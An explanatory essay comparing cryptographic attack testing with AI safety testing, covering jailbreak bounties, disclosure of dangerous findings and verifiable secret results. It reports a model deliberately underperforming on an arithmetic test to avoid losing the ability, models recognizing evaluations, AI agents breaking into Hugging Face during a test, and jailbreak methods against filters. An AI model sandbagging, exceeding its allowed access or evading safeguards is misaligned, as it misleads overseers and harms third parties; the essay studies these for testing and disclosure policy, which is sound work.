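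The attacker can therefore check the secret piece by piece, like someone opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. In the smallest version, the secret has 137 digits in base 3, or about 2^217 possible values. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives a formula that puts the typical number of tests at about 300. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, list the previously known general attacks, which would have needed about 2^108 steps.

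Sutherland writes that the extra points "have always been a concern", and researchers had already used them to attack variants of SIDH. But people had overlooked a theorem from a neighboring field, 14 years older than SIDH. Decru found the connection after trying to build on SIDH rather than break it. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that once they saw how the theorem applied, working out the attack took a day or two.

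Jao suggested that choosing the starting curve at random might stop the attack, but warned that this needed more analysis. Eleven days later, another participant on the mailing list pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break that version too.

SIKE's 11 years of survival were evidence that it could resist the methods its attackers knew. More attackers with the same training might not have changed the outcome. An organizer can reduce this problem by recruiting some attackers from other fields and by asking both the people who attack a system and those who build on it to report anything odd.

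### AES after 25 years

AES has survived for a quarter of a century. When NIST issued the standard in 2001, it promised to formally reevaluate it every five years. But in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Mouha (2021) writes that NIST had not yet tried to bring together what people had learned about AES since then. Mouha's review was the first from a board that NIST had created to check its cryptographic standards. NIST then revised the standard's text in 2023 but left the algorithm unchanged.

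Mouha found that, under ordinary conditions, attacks on AES with a 128-bit key still reached no more than seven rounds of the cipher, apart from slightly faster key searches. He concluded that two decades of public attack had not shown AES to be significantly weaker than expected when NIST chose it.

AES has held up less well against attackers who can get messages encrypted under several mathematically related keys. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published an attack of this kind on all 14 rounds of AES with a 256-bit key, which takes about 2^99.5 operations. Software that chooses each key at random avoids the problem, but anyone who relied on AES-256 to withstand related keys would have been wrong for eight years without knowing it.

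AES's record is still much better evidence than Rainbow's. Cryptographers have kept publishing attacks on weakened versions of AES, which shows they kept trying to break it. The algorithm has also stayed the same, so a failed attack from 2005 is evidence about the cipher people use today. But people cite AES as an example partly because it survived, and DES and SHA-1 were once trusted standards too.

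### When every attempt fails

Testers can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate even if they never see it fail. If each attempt to break the system independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 failed attempts, an organizer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

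This bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. If someone had submitted a million random signatures to Rainbow, every one would almost certainly have failed, and the formula would have put the success rate below three in a million. Beullens could still have recovered the key in a weekend. An attacker looks for the rare input that works and can then reuse it.

Organizers can get a more useful bound by counting attackers instead of attempts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in 2025 on a trial of Anthropic's filters in which 183 active participants worked over two months for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 total hours. With 183 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.6%, so as many as one in 60 similar people might succeed with similar effort.

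The filters in that trial blocked too many harmless requests and took too much compute to run, so Anthropic revised them. It then invited the public to attack the new version for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

One person in 339 is about 0.3%, well within the limit from the first trial. If 0.3% of attackers could have beaten the original filters, a trial with 183 people would still have had a 58% chance of finding no successful attack. The first result therefore did not prove that the filters were unbreakable, and the success in the second trial within weeks is unsurprising even without considering the changes to the filters.

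Anthropic used filters of this kind to protect Claude Opus 4 when it released the model that May. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. An attacker needs to see only whether the filter flagged each request. The software looks for requests near the filter's boundary, where a small change affects the decision, and uses them to improve the attack in stages. The method produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters.

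The software gets many requests flagged while it searches, so a developer that monitors accounts could catch it. But the hours people had spent typing prompts showed little about how well the filters would withstand this kind of search.

### New versions every few months

An AI model's test record also becomes outdated much faster than a cipher's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. NIST's first evaluation round alone gave researchers 15 months to attack the signature candidates. A 15-month test of Opus 4, begun at its release, would have ended well after newer models had replaced it.

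After an attack on the signature scheme Picnic, its designers changed it, and Bernstein counted the new version as a new cryptosystem. His approach suggests that a retrained AI model should also start a new record of withstanding attacks, because retraining can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it.

A developer could retest every version. Software can replay all the known jailbreaks overnight, but this checks only for old attacks, so people or AI attackers also have to look for new ones. If a full test takes 2,000 expert hours and a developer releases six versions a year, testing them all takes 12,000 hours a year, or about six people working full time. A large developer could afford that, though six people with the right skills may be hard to find. For minor updates, the developer could run a shorter test and extend it if the new version behaves differently from the old one.

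Developers can also test the parts that several models share. If the same filter protects four successive models, attacks on any of them provide evidence about the filter, and that evidence can accumulate over years, as it does for a cipher.

But a filter that was adequate for one model may fail with a more capable one. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) found that writing in simple ciphers could get around GPT-4's refusal training. A filter that can't read ciphers can still protect a model that can't read them either, but it will miss enciphered requests that a more capable model understands. Organizers therefore need to test the shared part again with each new model, even if more briefly than at first.

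### Models that recognize a test

AES performs the same calculation whether a tester or a bank is using it, but a language model may be able to detect when it is being tested and behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group. This shows that models can often recognize a test when asked, but not that they behave differently when they recognize one.

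In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test along with documents it could read first. It scored 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they stated that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. The researchers supplied the motive, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models underperform in ordinary tests. It does show that a model can score low because of what would follow from a high score.

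The risk is greatest for dangerous-capability tests, because a model that hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it. It also affects safeguard tests if a model refuses more often when a request looks like a test. A simple filter that scores each request separately doesn't try to detect tests, so its results are easier to trust.

Organizers can base test prompts on real conversations and remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. They can also run the same task twice, once with a hint that it is a test and once with a hint that it is real. If the results differ, the model's behavior depends on whether it treats the task as a test, and the organizers should not rely on the better-looking score. Matching results don't rule out this dependence, because the model may have ignored both hints.

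### Testers who stop too early

A model can also fail a capability test because the testers did a poor job. Google DeepMind researchers reported a 29% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, and another team later reached 72%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reached 95% with ordinary prompting, standard tools and repeated attempts. The teams used different models, so better testing accounts for only part of the improvement. Still, anyone who took 29% as the limit for language models of that period would have badly underestimated them.

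The same thing happens in cryptanalysis, as when Claude stopped trying to break seven-round AES until a researcher made it continue. A failed attack leaves a cipher as strong as it was, but a tester who misses a dangerous ability may lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

Organizers can measure how good their testers are by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Retraining on a few good examples was often enough. An organizer could give testers a locked model alongside the real one. If the testers miss the hidden ability, their failure to find an ability in the real model is weak evidence that it isn't there.

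A report of a failed search should also state how much effort went into it, so that readers can tell a month of expert work from an afternoon of typing questions. It should give the number of people and their expertise, the hours they worked, the tools and computing power they used, how many times the model tried each task, and whether they could retrain the model.

The report should show how results changed as effort increased. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks on its first attempt, 31% within ten attempts and 42% within 100. Each tenfold increase adds 11 percentage points, so the 42% reflects the testers' budget more than the model's limit. If the figures were 20%, 24% and 24%, the testers would have better reason to think they were near the limit for that method. A better method could still raise the score, so the developer should repeat the test when one appears, even if the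 model hasn't changed.

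## Deciding which findings are too dangerous to publish

NIST makes every attack on its candidate algorithms public. Anthropic acted similarly in July 2026, and for its attack on seven-round AES it also released Claude's written reasoning from when it found the main idea. An organizer should ask why this practice is safe in cryptography before copying it for a dangerous AI capability.

The argument for publishing an attack on a candidate has four premises:

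1. Nobody depends on the candidate yet, so the attack has no victims.
2. The designers can repair the candidate, or NIST can drop it.
3. The attack is useless against anything else.
4. Outsiders can check the attack and correct any mistakes in it.

All four conditions held for HAWK. No product used it, its designers could withdraw it, and anyone could run Anthropic's code. According to Anthropic, the attack did not affect the other signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

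Even in cryptography, the premises sometimes fail. Companies were already using AES when researchers published the timing attacks on it. Publishing IBM's secret design criteria for DES would have revealed a method of attack that also worked on other ciphers.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why armies can be right to hide their defenses and cryptographers right to publish theirs. Swire imagines a path with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but then the trespasser's friends know where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. Hiding a cipher's design helps much less, because attackers can easily test the cipher again and again.

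The defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. A hidden camera keeps its advantage longer, because an intruder can walk past it many times without discovering it.

An online AI model can have both a filter that blocks requests and software that silently monitors for suspicious accounts. An attacker can see when the filter refuses a request and try another wording, but gets no such feedback from the monitoring software. A developer therefore has a better reason to hide what makes that software flag an account than to hide how the filter works.

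Swire developed these ideas into a model in 2004. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes it as a grid that plots how much disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | "Open source": publish, as with a flaw in a NIST candidate | "Public domain": publishing makes little difference |
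| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Information sharing": tell defenders and try to keep attackers from finding out | "Military": keep it secret, as with the location of a minefield |

People who favor openness assume that disclosure will give attackers little help, lead to better defenses and spread those defenses to others. Swire concluded that secrecy is useful more often than they admit, because at least one of these assumptions often fails. But Swire's model only ranks effects as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so it can't settle a close case.

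### Why rules from software security may not fit

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University criticized the delay with another argument from that field. They built and published their own version, partly to show that an attacker could do the same and that holding the model back was futile.

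Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that publishing AI findings is comparable to publishing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because the company can write a patch within weeks, send it to users over the internet and remove the flaw completely. Attackers may also have found the flaw already, since software always has flaws to find.

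Other fields lack such easy repairs. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, lock by lock. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

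Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They were thinking mainly of uses that exploit ordinary human habits nobody can patch, such as faking a person's voice on the telephone. A jailbreak of an online model is closer to a software flaw because one company can change the model for everyone.

Organizers also ask who would gain from publication. The most capable attackers could have discovered the finding themselves, and the least capable can't use it. Publication helps the attackers in between, who can use a method once it's explained but wouldn't have come up with it. Organizers therefore shouldn't dismiss a risk just because a foreign government probably already knows the method.

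Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could make it at the same time. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

### Three findings about AI models

The four premises give different results for a jailbreak of an online model, a jailbreak of a model whose weights are public, and a demonstration that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

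| Premise | Jailbreak of an online model | Jailbreak of released weights | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody depends on the target yet | False | False | False, because the possible victims are the public |
| Defenders can repair or drop it | Mostly true | False for copies people already have | Partly true for the model, false for the instructions |
| The attack is useless elsewhere | Often false | Often false | False, because the instructions work without the model |
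| Outsiders can check it | True until the developer changes the model | True | False for nearly everyone |

The developer of an online model can usually do something about a jailbreak if it knows about it, so the finding belongs in Swire's information-sharing box. To illustrate with invented numbers why the order of disclosure matters, suppose 20 people already use a jailbreak and the developer needs ten days to block it. If the finder tells only the developer, attackers get 20 × 10 = 200 person-days of use. If the finder publishes at once and 2,000 more people start using the jailbreak, those new users alone get 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 person-days. If the finder tells nobody and the developer takes 100 days to notice the jailbreak and ten more to block it, the original 20 people get 20 × 110 = 2,200.

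A private report is best in this example, but only if the developer acts on it. If the developer ignores the report, those 20 people get 7,300 person-days in a year. An agreed publication date pressures the developer to act. Since many jailbreaks also work on other companies' models, the finder or a coordinator should warn those companies before that date. The public report can then describe the method without the harmful answers it produced.

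**A jailbreak of released weights** is the easiest of the three findings to check, because anyone with a copy can repeat the attack, and the hardest to repair, because the developer can't recall the copies. But keeping one more jailbreak secret may achieve little, since attackers already know they can retrain a model to stop refusing. In that case, the finding belongs in the public-domain box, and publishing it at least informs people deciding whether to release the next model.

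If someone finds a new method that brings out a dangerous ability nobody knew the model had, publishing the method could help attackers a great deal, and no developer could take the ability away. The finder should tell the developer and government specialists first. The most useful defenders may be outside the AI industry, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

None of the four premises fully holds when the finding is that a model can help with a pathogen. Withdrawing the model would not remove instructions that someone had already published. Defenses against a disease can take years to develop, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

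Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Three of his categories help separate the parts of this finding:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A model's complete answer to a dangerous question could be one.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible.
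- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known facts matter most. A list of test questions could be one even if every answer is in a library, because it shows an attacker which steps specialists worry about.

Publishing only that a model gives serious help with pathogens carries some idea hazard, since it might encourage someone to try. That hazard is now small. According to an article in Lawfare, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed within a few months that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. Attackers would learn little from another such statement, but legislators and customers need to know which models it applies to.

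### Could the AES process serve nuclear hot lines?

In *The AES Project*, the cryptologist Thomas Berson (2020) asks whether NIST's procedure could help in another secret field, where rival governments would use it to develop parts of their nuclear command and communication systems, most likely a crisis hot line.

He attributes the success of AES to a clear vision of the outcome, explicit requirements, trust among the participants and an existing community. Cryptographers had been meeting at their own association's conferences since 1982. Almost every AES designer belonged to that association, as did NIST's main organizers.

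A hot line would be much harder to start. Its builders would include military and policy people from countries with long histories of distrust, and some of those countries might consider the line itself a legitimate target for spying. Berson asks whether governments could resist subverting the process while it was under way. He recommends allowing years for the work and holding meetings in each participant's territory, but offers no solution to subversion.

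He also doubts that a hot line needs new cryptography. The parties know each other in advance and can deliver their keys by hand, so existing methods should be enough. Governments already protect secrets with openly tested algorithms. In June 2003, the National Security Agency approved AES for classified information, requiring 192- or 256-bit keys for top secret material.

This suggests that the organizers of a secret AI test can publish the test software and scoring rules, and let outsiders check them for mistakes using harmless questions. The organizers then need to protect only the dangerous questions and the answers.

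Berson's worry about subversion is harder to address. An intelligence agency that tests a model's hacking ability might find a weakness it would rather use than report. Organizers can reduce this risk by giving the results to a second body that has no interest in using them.

### How biology testers divide the information

Some testers publish questions after removing the dangerous ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security in the first version of their test. They avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about closely related knowledge, such as earlier steps or separate components.

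The team also screened the questions in three stages. First, it removed any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and used them to check the public set. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' hazardous knowledge. The public questions were therefore a reasonable substitute for the private ones, at least for those two models. Li and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. A low score is better evidence that a model is safe, since a model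 without the facts probably can't help much.

Other question sets stay private. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. Beam's developer ran all 100 text-only questions in the July 2026 version. Naming the version and the number of questions lets readers see whether two developers ran the same test, without revealing the questions.

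SecureBio, which also tests models before release, has published rules for what it withholds. Before removing hazardous material, it checks the material against a reference set of requests that models should refuse, consults outside specialists, or does both. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavorable findings. If it removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

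SecureBio reports results only as overall statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train for them. This also limits the attention hazard, because a score for each stage of making a weapon would show an attacker where the model was most useful.

### How nuclear testers divide it

Nuclear testers publish much less. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency gives even the company only high-level figures and guidance, to protect sensitive information.

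In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a filter for conversations about nuclear topics. In preliminary tests, the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. The public therefore knows something about how well the safeguard works but little about how dangerous the model would be without it.

US law partly explains the difference from biology. Biologists can write test questions from published papers, as Li and colleagues did. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. If a model correctly answered a question about weapon design, a private tester might not be allowed to keep the answer, let alone publish it.

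### A trial that published its result

Testers can sometimes avoid producing dangerous information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

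Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks, such as keeping cells alive. The researchers used harmless materials and chose tasks whose products did not fit together, so success would not give anyone a dangerous virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

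Some of the other results favored the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial and published their analysis code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with models in the trial. The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

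The board approved a result that many readers would find reassuring, and outsiders can't know whether it would have approved an alarming one. Suppose a board reviews ten trials, four of them alarming, and publishes all six reassuring results but only one alarming one. The public would see one alarming result in seven instead of four in ten. To prevent this, organizers should commit, before anyone knows the overall result, to publishing it.

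### Harm from the test itself

A test can also do harm before its findings are published. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Lawfare article warns that biology tests themselves could violate US export-control law. If a test gets a model to write a working recipe, someone could steal the recipe.

Bostrom notes that people can respond to an information hazard by investing less in discovering the information, without suppressing anything. Organizers of an AI test should therefore ask whether the decision about release depends on having the dangerous answer, and use a harmless stand-in if it would lead to the same decision.

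### The case against secrecy

Keeping a test secret can hide its flaws. Li and colleagues complain that private tests cover only a few specific scenarios, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe in others. Outsiders can't point out missing scenarios if they don't know which ones the testers chose. Even a sound closed review, such as Skipjack's, gives skeptics no evidence they can check.

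Secrecy also favors established organizations. A large developer can arrange classified tests with the Department of Energy, while a university group may never get clearance to see the questions. If only approved testers can examine a method, they face little competition from people with a better one. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. A developer could, for example, withhold a result as hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

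The public also has to trust the people who keep the secret. Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* argues that citizens can't evaluate countermeasures they aren't allowed to know about, and that security can't improve without public debate. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status, which gives insiders a personal reason to keep them. Clumsy secrecy can also increase the danger, because an attacker may conclude that a hidden idea is valuable.

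These are good reasons to publish how testers work and what they conclude, but much weaker reasons to publish a recipe for a pathogen, which the public doesn't need in order to judge whether a developer acted responsibly. When specialists disagree about an item, organizers should hold it back for a fixed period and then review the decision, because they can release it later but can't take it back once it is published.

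### Who should see what

A single test produces several kinds of information, and organizers can choose a different audience for each.

| Item | Recommended audience | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Everyone, including the scoring rules and the plan for analyzing the results | Hong and colleagues published their plan and code |
| Test questions | Everyone, if specialists consider them harmless. Otherwise, only the testers and a few outside reviewers | Li and colleagues published thousands of questions and withheld 122. SecureBio keeps some whole sets private |
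| Model answers | Everyone for harmless examples. For dangerous answers, only the graders and the few people who must fix the problem | SecureBio withholds hazardous material and states whether this affects its conclusions |
| Attack method | The affected developers first, then everyone after a repair or an agreed date. Government specialists first if nobody can repair the problem | Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July |
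| Overall result | Everyone, with the model version, the effort spent and the uncertainty, but without a breakdown by weapon-making step | Hong and colleagues published their result. Anthropic does not publish its nuclear results |

Organizers can publish the method without publishing every example that explains it. A scoring guide might state that an answer must include all the essential steps, but the list of those steps for a real pathogen should be kept with the restricted answers. Organizers can illustrate the guide with a harmless procedure instead.

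The organizers should also check what the published items reveal together. A report might safely name the model that gives the most help with pathogens, and a separate paper might safely describe a jailbreak, but someone who reads both may learn which jailbreak to use on that model. One person should therefore review everything the organizers plan to release from a test, including blog posts and conference talks.

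An agreed publication date works well for most jailbreaks, but badly for one that gets a model to give serious help with a weapon and that the developer hasn't managed to block. Publishing that jailbreak on schedule would put pressure on the developer but endanger the public. On the agreed date, the finder could instead publish a warning that identifies the model and describes the severity of the problem, but withhold the method. The developer would still face pressure from customers and regulators, and attackers would learn that a jailbreak exists but not how to carry it out.

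## Testing in private while keeping results checkable

When a finding has to stay secret, outsiders can't reproduce it, so they need some other reason to believe it. Cryptographers faced this problem three times in 2026. Google published a mathematical proof that it had improved an attack, without revealing the improvement. Anthropic let a group of specialists read its papers two weeks before everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI then reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography to the US government and published no evidence.

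### Google's proof without the attack

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, and could be done in minutes. They had found better circuits, which are lists of the elementary operations the computer would perform.

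Google's researchers kept the circuits secret because people can't replace this cryptography quickly. They also worried that an unsupported claim could damage a cryptocurrency by frightening its owners. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to disclose in the same way.

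Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example of a zero-knowledge proof. Someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. Software turns each step of the calculation into equations and produces a proof from them. Anyone can use the proof to check that the program ran correctly and returned 5, but they can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

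In Google's version, the secret was a circuit and the public program tested it:

1. The program calculates a fingerprint of the circuit. Google publishes the fingerprint, so it can't swap in a different circuit later.
2. The program uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test problems, so Google can't choose easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every problem and stops if any answer is wrong.
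4. It counts the qubits and the expensive operations, called Toffoli gates, and stops if there are more than Google claimed.

The proof shows that the program ran to the end. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9,024 chance, or about 2^−130, of passing all 9,024 tests. Google needed this many because a cheater could make a trivial change to a bad circuit, get a new set of test inputs and try again. With only 900 tests, a circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,500 tries.

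The proof covers only part of Google's claim. The circuit performs one step, adding two points on the curve, and the full attack repeats this step 28 times. In the version that saves qubits, each step takes up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates, plus about 200,000 for looking up values in tables. The total is about 81 million, within the 90 million Google announced. Outsiders can check this sum because the formula is public. The number of physical qubits and the running time also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof doesn't test.

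### A forged proof and a rediscovered secret

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that seemed to beat Google's, and Google's original software accepted it. The forged proof's circuit appeared to need 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, whereas Google's circuits needed at least 1,175 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Google's program had not checked that each operation in the circuit had a valid code, and an invalid code could make the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. A second bug allowed operations that no quantum circuit can perform. Google has since fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits considers Google's scientific claims unaffected.

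People who relied on the proof had to trust Google's program instead of Google's researchers. That was still an improvement, because Google had published the program, so outsiders could find the bugs. An organizer who wants to use such a proof should first publish the checking program and pay people to try to forge a result.

The secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, reports in a personal blog post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), that the French researcher André Schrottenloher matched the hidden circuits and slightly reduced the number of Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher had worked out the main idea from Google's earlier papers, one of which explained how to multiply using fewer qubits.

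Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks researchers should publish instead.

Cryptographers had already argued about this in April on NIST's mailing list. Simon (2026) started the thread, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, by asking whether anyone had reviewed the attack independently. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Jeffrey Burdges saw no need for secrecy, since a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. Both have a point, because once Google had fixed its program, the proof was good evidence of the resources the attack needs, and hiding the circuits delayed other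 people only briefly.

A similar proof would be hard to produce for a dangerous AI capability. Google's program could check whether an answer was correct, but a specialist has to judge an answer about a pathogen. The proof would also take far more computing. Google's tests took up to about 150 billion simulated operations in total. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion calculations to produce a single token, and an evaluation may need millions of tokens.

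### The lattice papers and their reviewers

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic sent draft papers about lattice cryptography to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. That group became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic published four papers and CIRG published its opinion.

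The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is no practical threat. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and previously known attacks would need far less computation. The new attack gains its advantage as each structured piece of a lattice gets larger, but NIST's standards increase security by using more pieces of the same size.

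Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The group took this as meaningful evidence for the security of the less structured lattices. It expected researchers to improve the new attack, but did not know whether they could improve it enough to matter.

The group advised people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics and make each scheme easy to replace. It also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what the companies had tried and how much effort they had spent.

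The five experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher in 1993 could not show it to anyone. CIRG could persuade people much more easily because anyone could read the papers on the day it gave its opinion. Specialists could check the opinion, and it helped readers who couldn't assess the mathematics.

Anthropic had published computer-checked proofs of its results, but one part of the work still needed checking. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that proof-checking software confirms that a proof follows from a formal statement, but someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Only AI models had done that so far.

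Two weeks of rumors preceded publication. One cryptographer posted about having seen a "very significant" result, but said it did not concern RSA, the widely used public-key system. Others falsely claimed on social media that someone had broken RSA. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes professors Toby Murray and Steven Galbraith. Murray objected to how long the speculation had lasted. Galbraith called the result over-hyped and pointed out that Anthropic had not reported how long the project ran or what it cost.

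Anthropic could have announced on November 16 that reviewers were reading a theoretical result about lattices, that the result did not affect systems in use, and that the papers would appear on November 30. By Gidney's argument, the announcement might have drawn other researchers to the problem, but for a result with no practical use, that would have done less harm than the rumors.

### A secret with nothing to check

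On December 2, NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the cryptography and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, publicly supported a faster move to post-quantum standards.

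Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish replacing the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

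They have good reasons to keep the methods secret while people still depend on this cryptography. But outsiders had nothing to check, not even the name of an algorithm, and immediately began guessing.

NSA published guidance telling operators of classified systems which algorithms to remove and which could serve as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from it that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe those algorithms as broken, and that NSA had not approved any of them for classified systems anyway. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

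Valsorda may be wrong about the curves, but protective advice always reveals part of a secret, because people need to know what to protect. An organizer should decide beforehand how much of the secret the advice will reveal and state that part openly.

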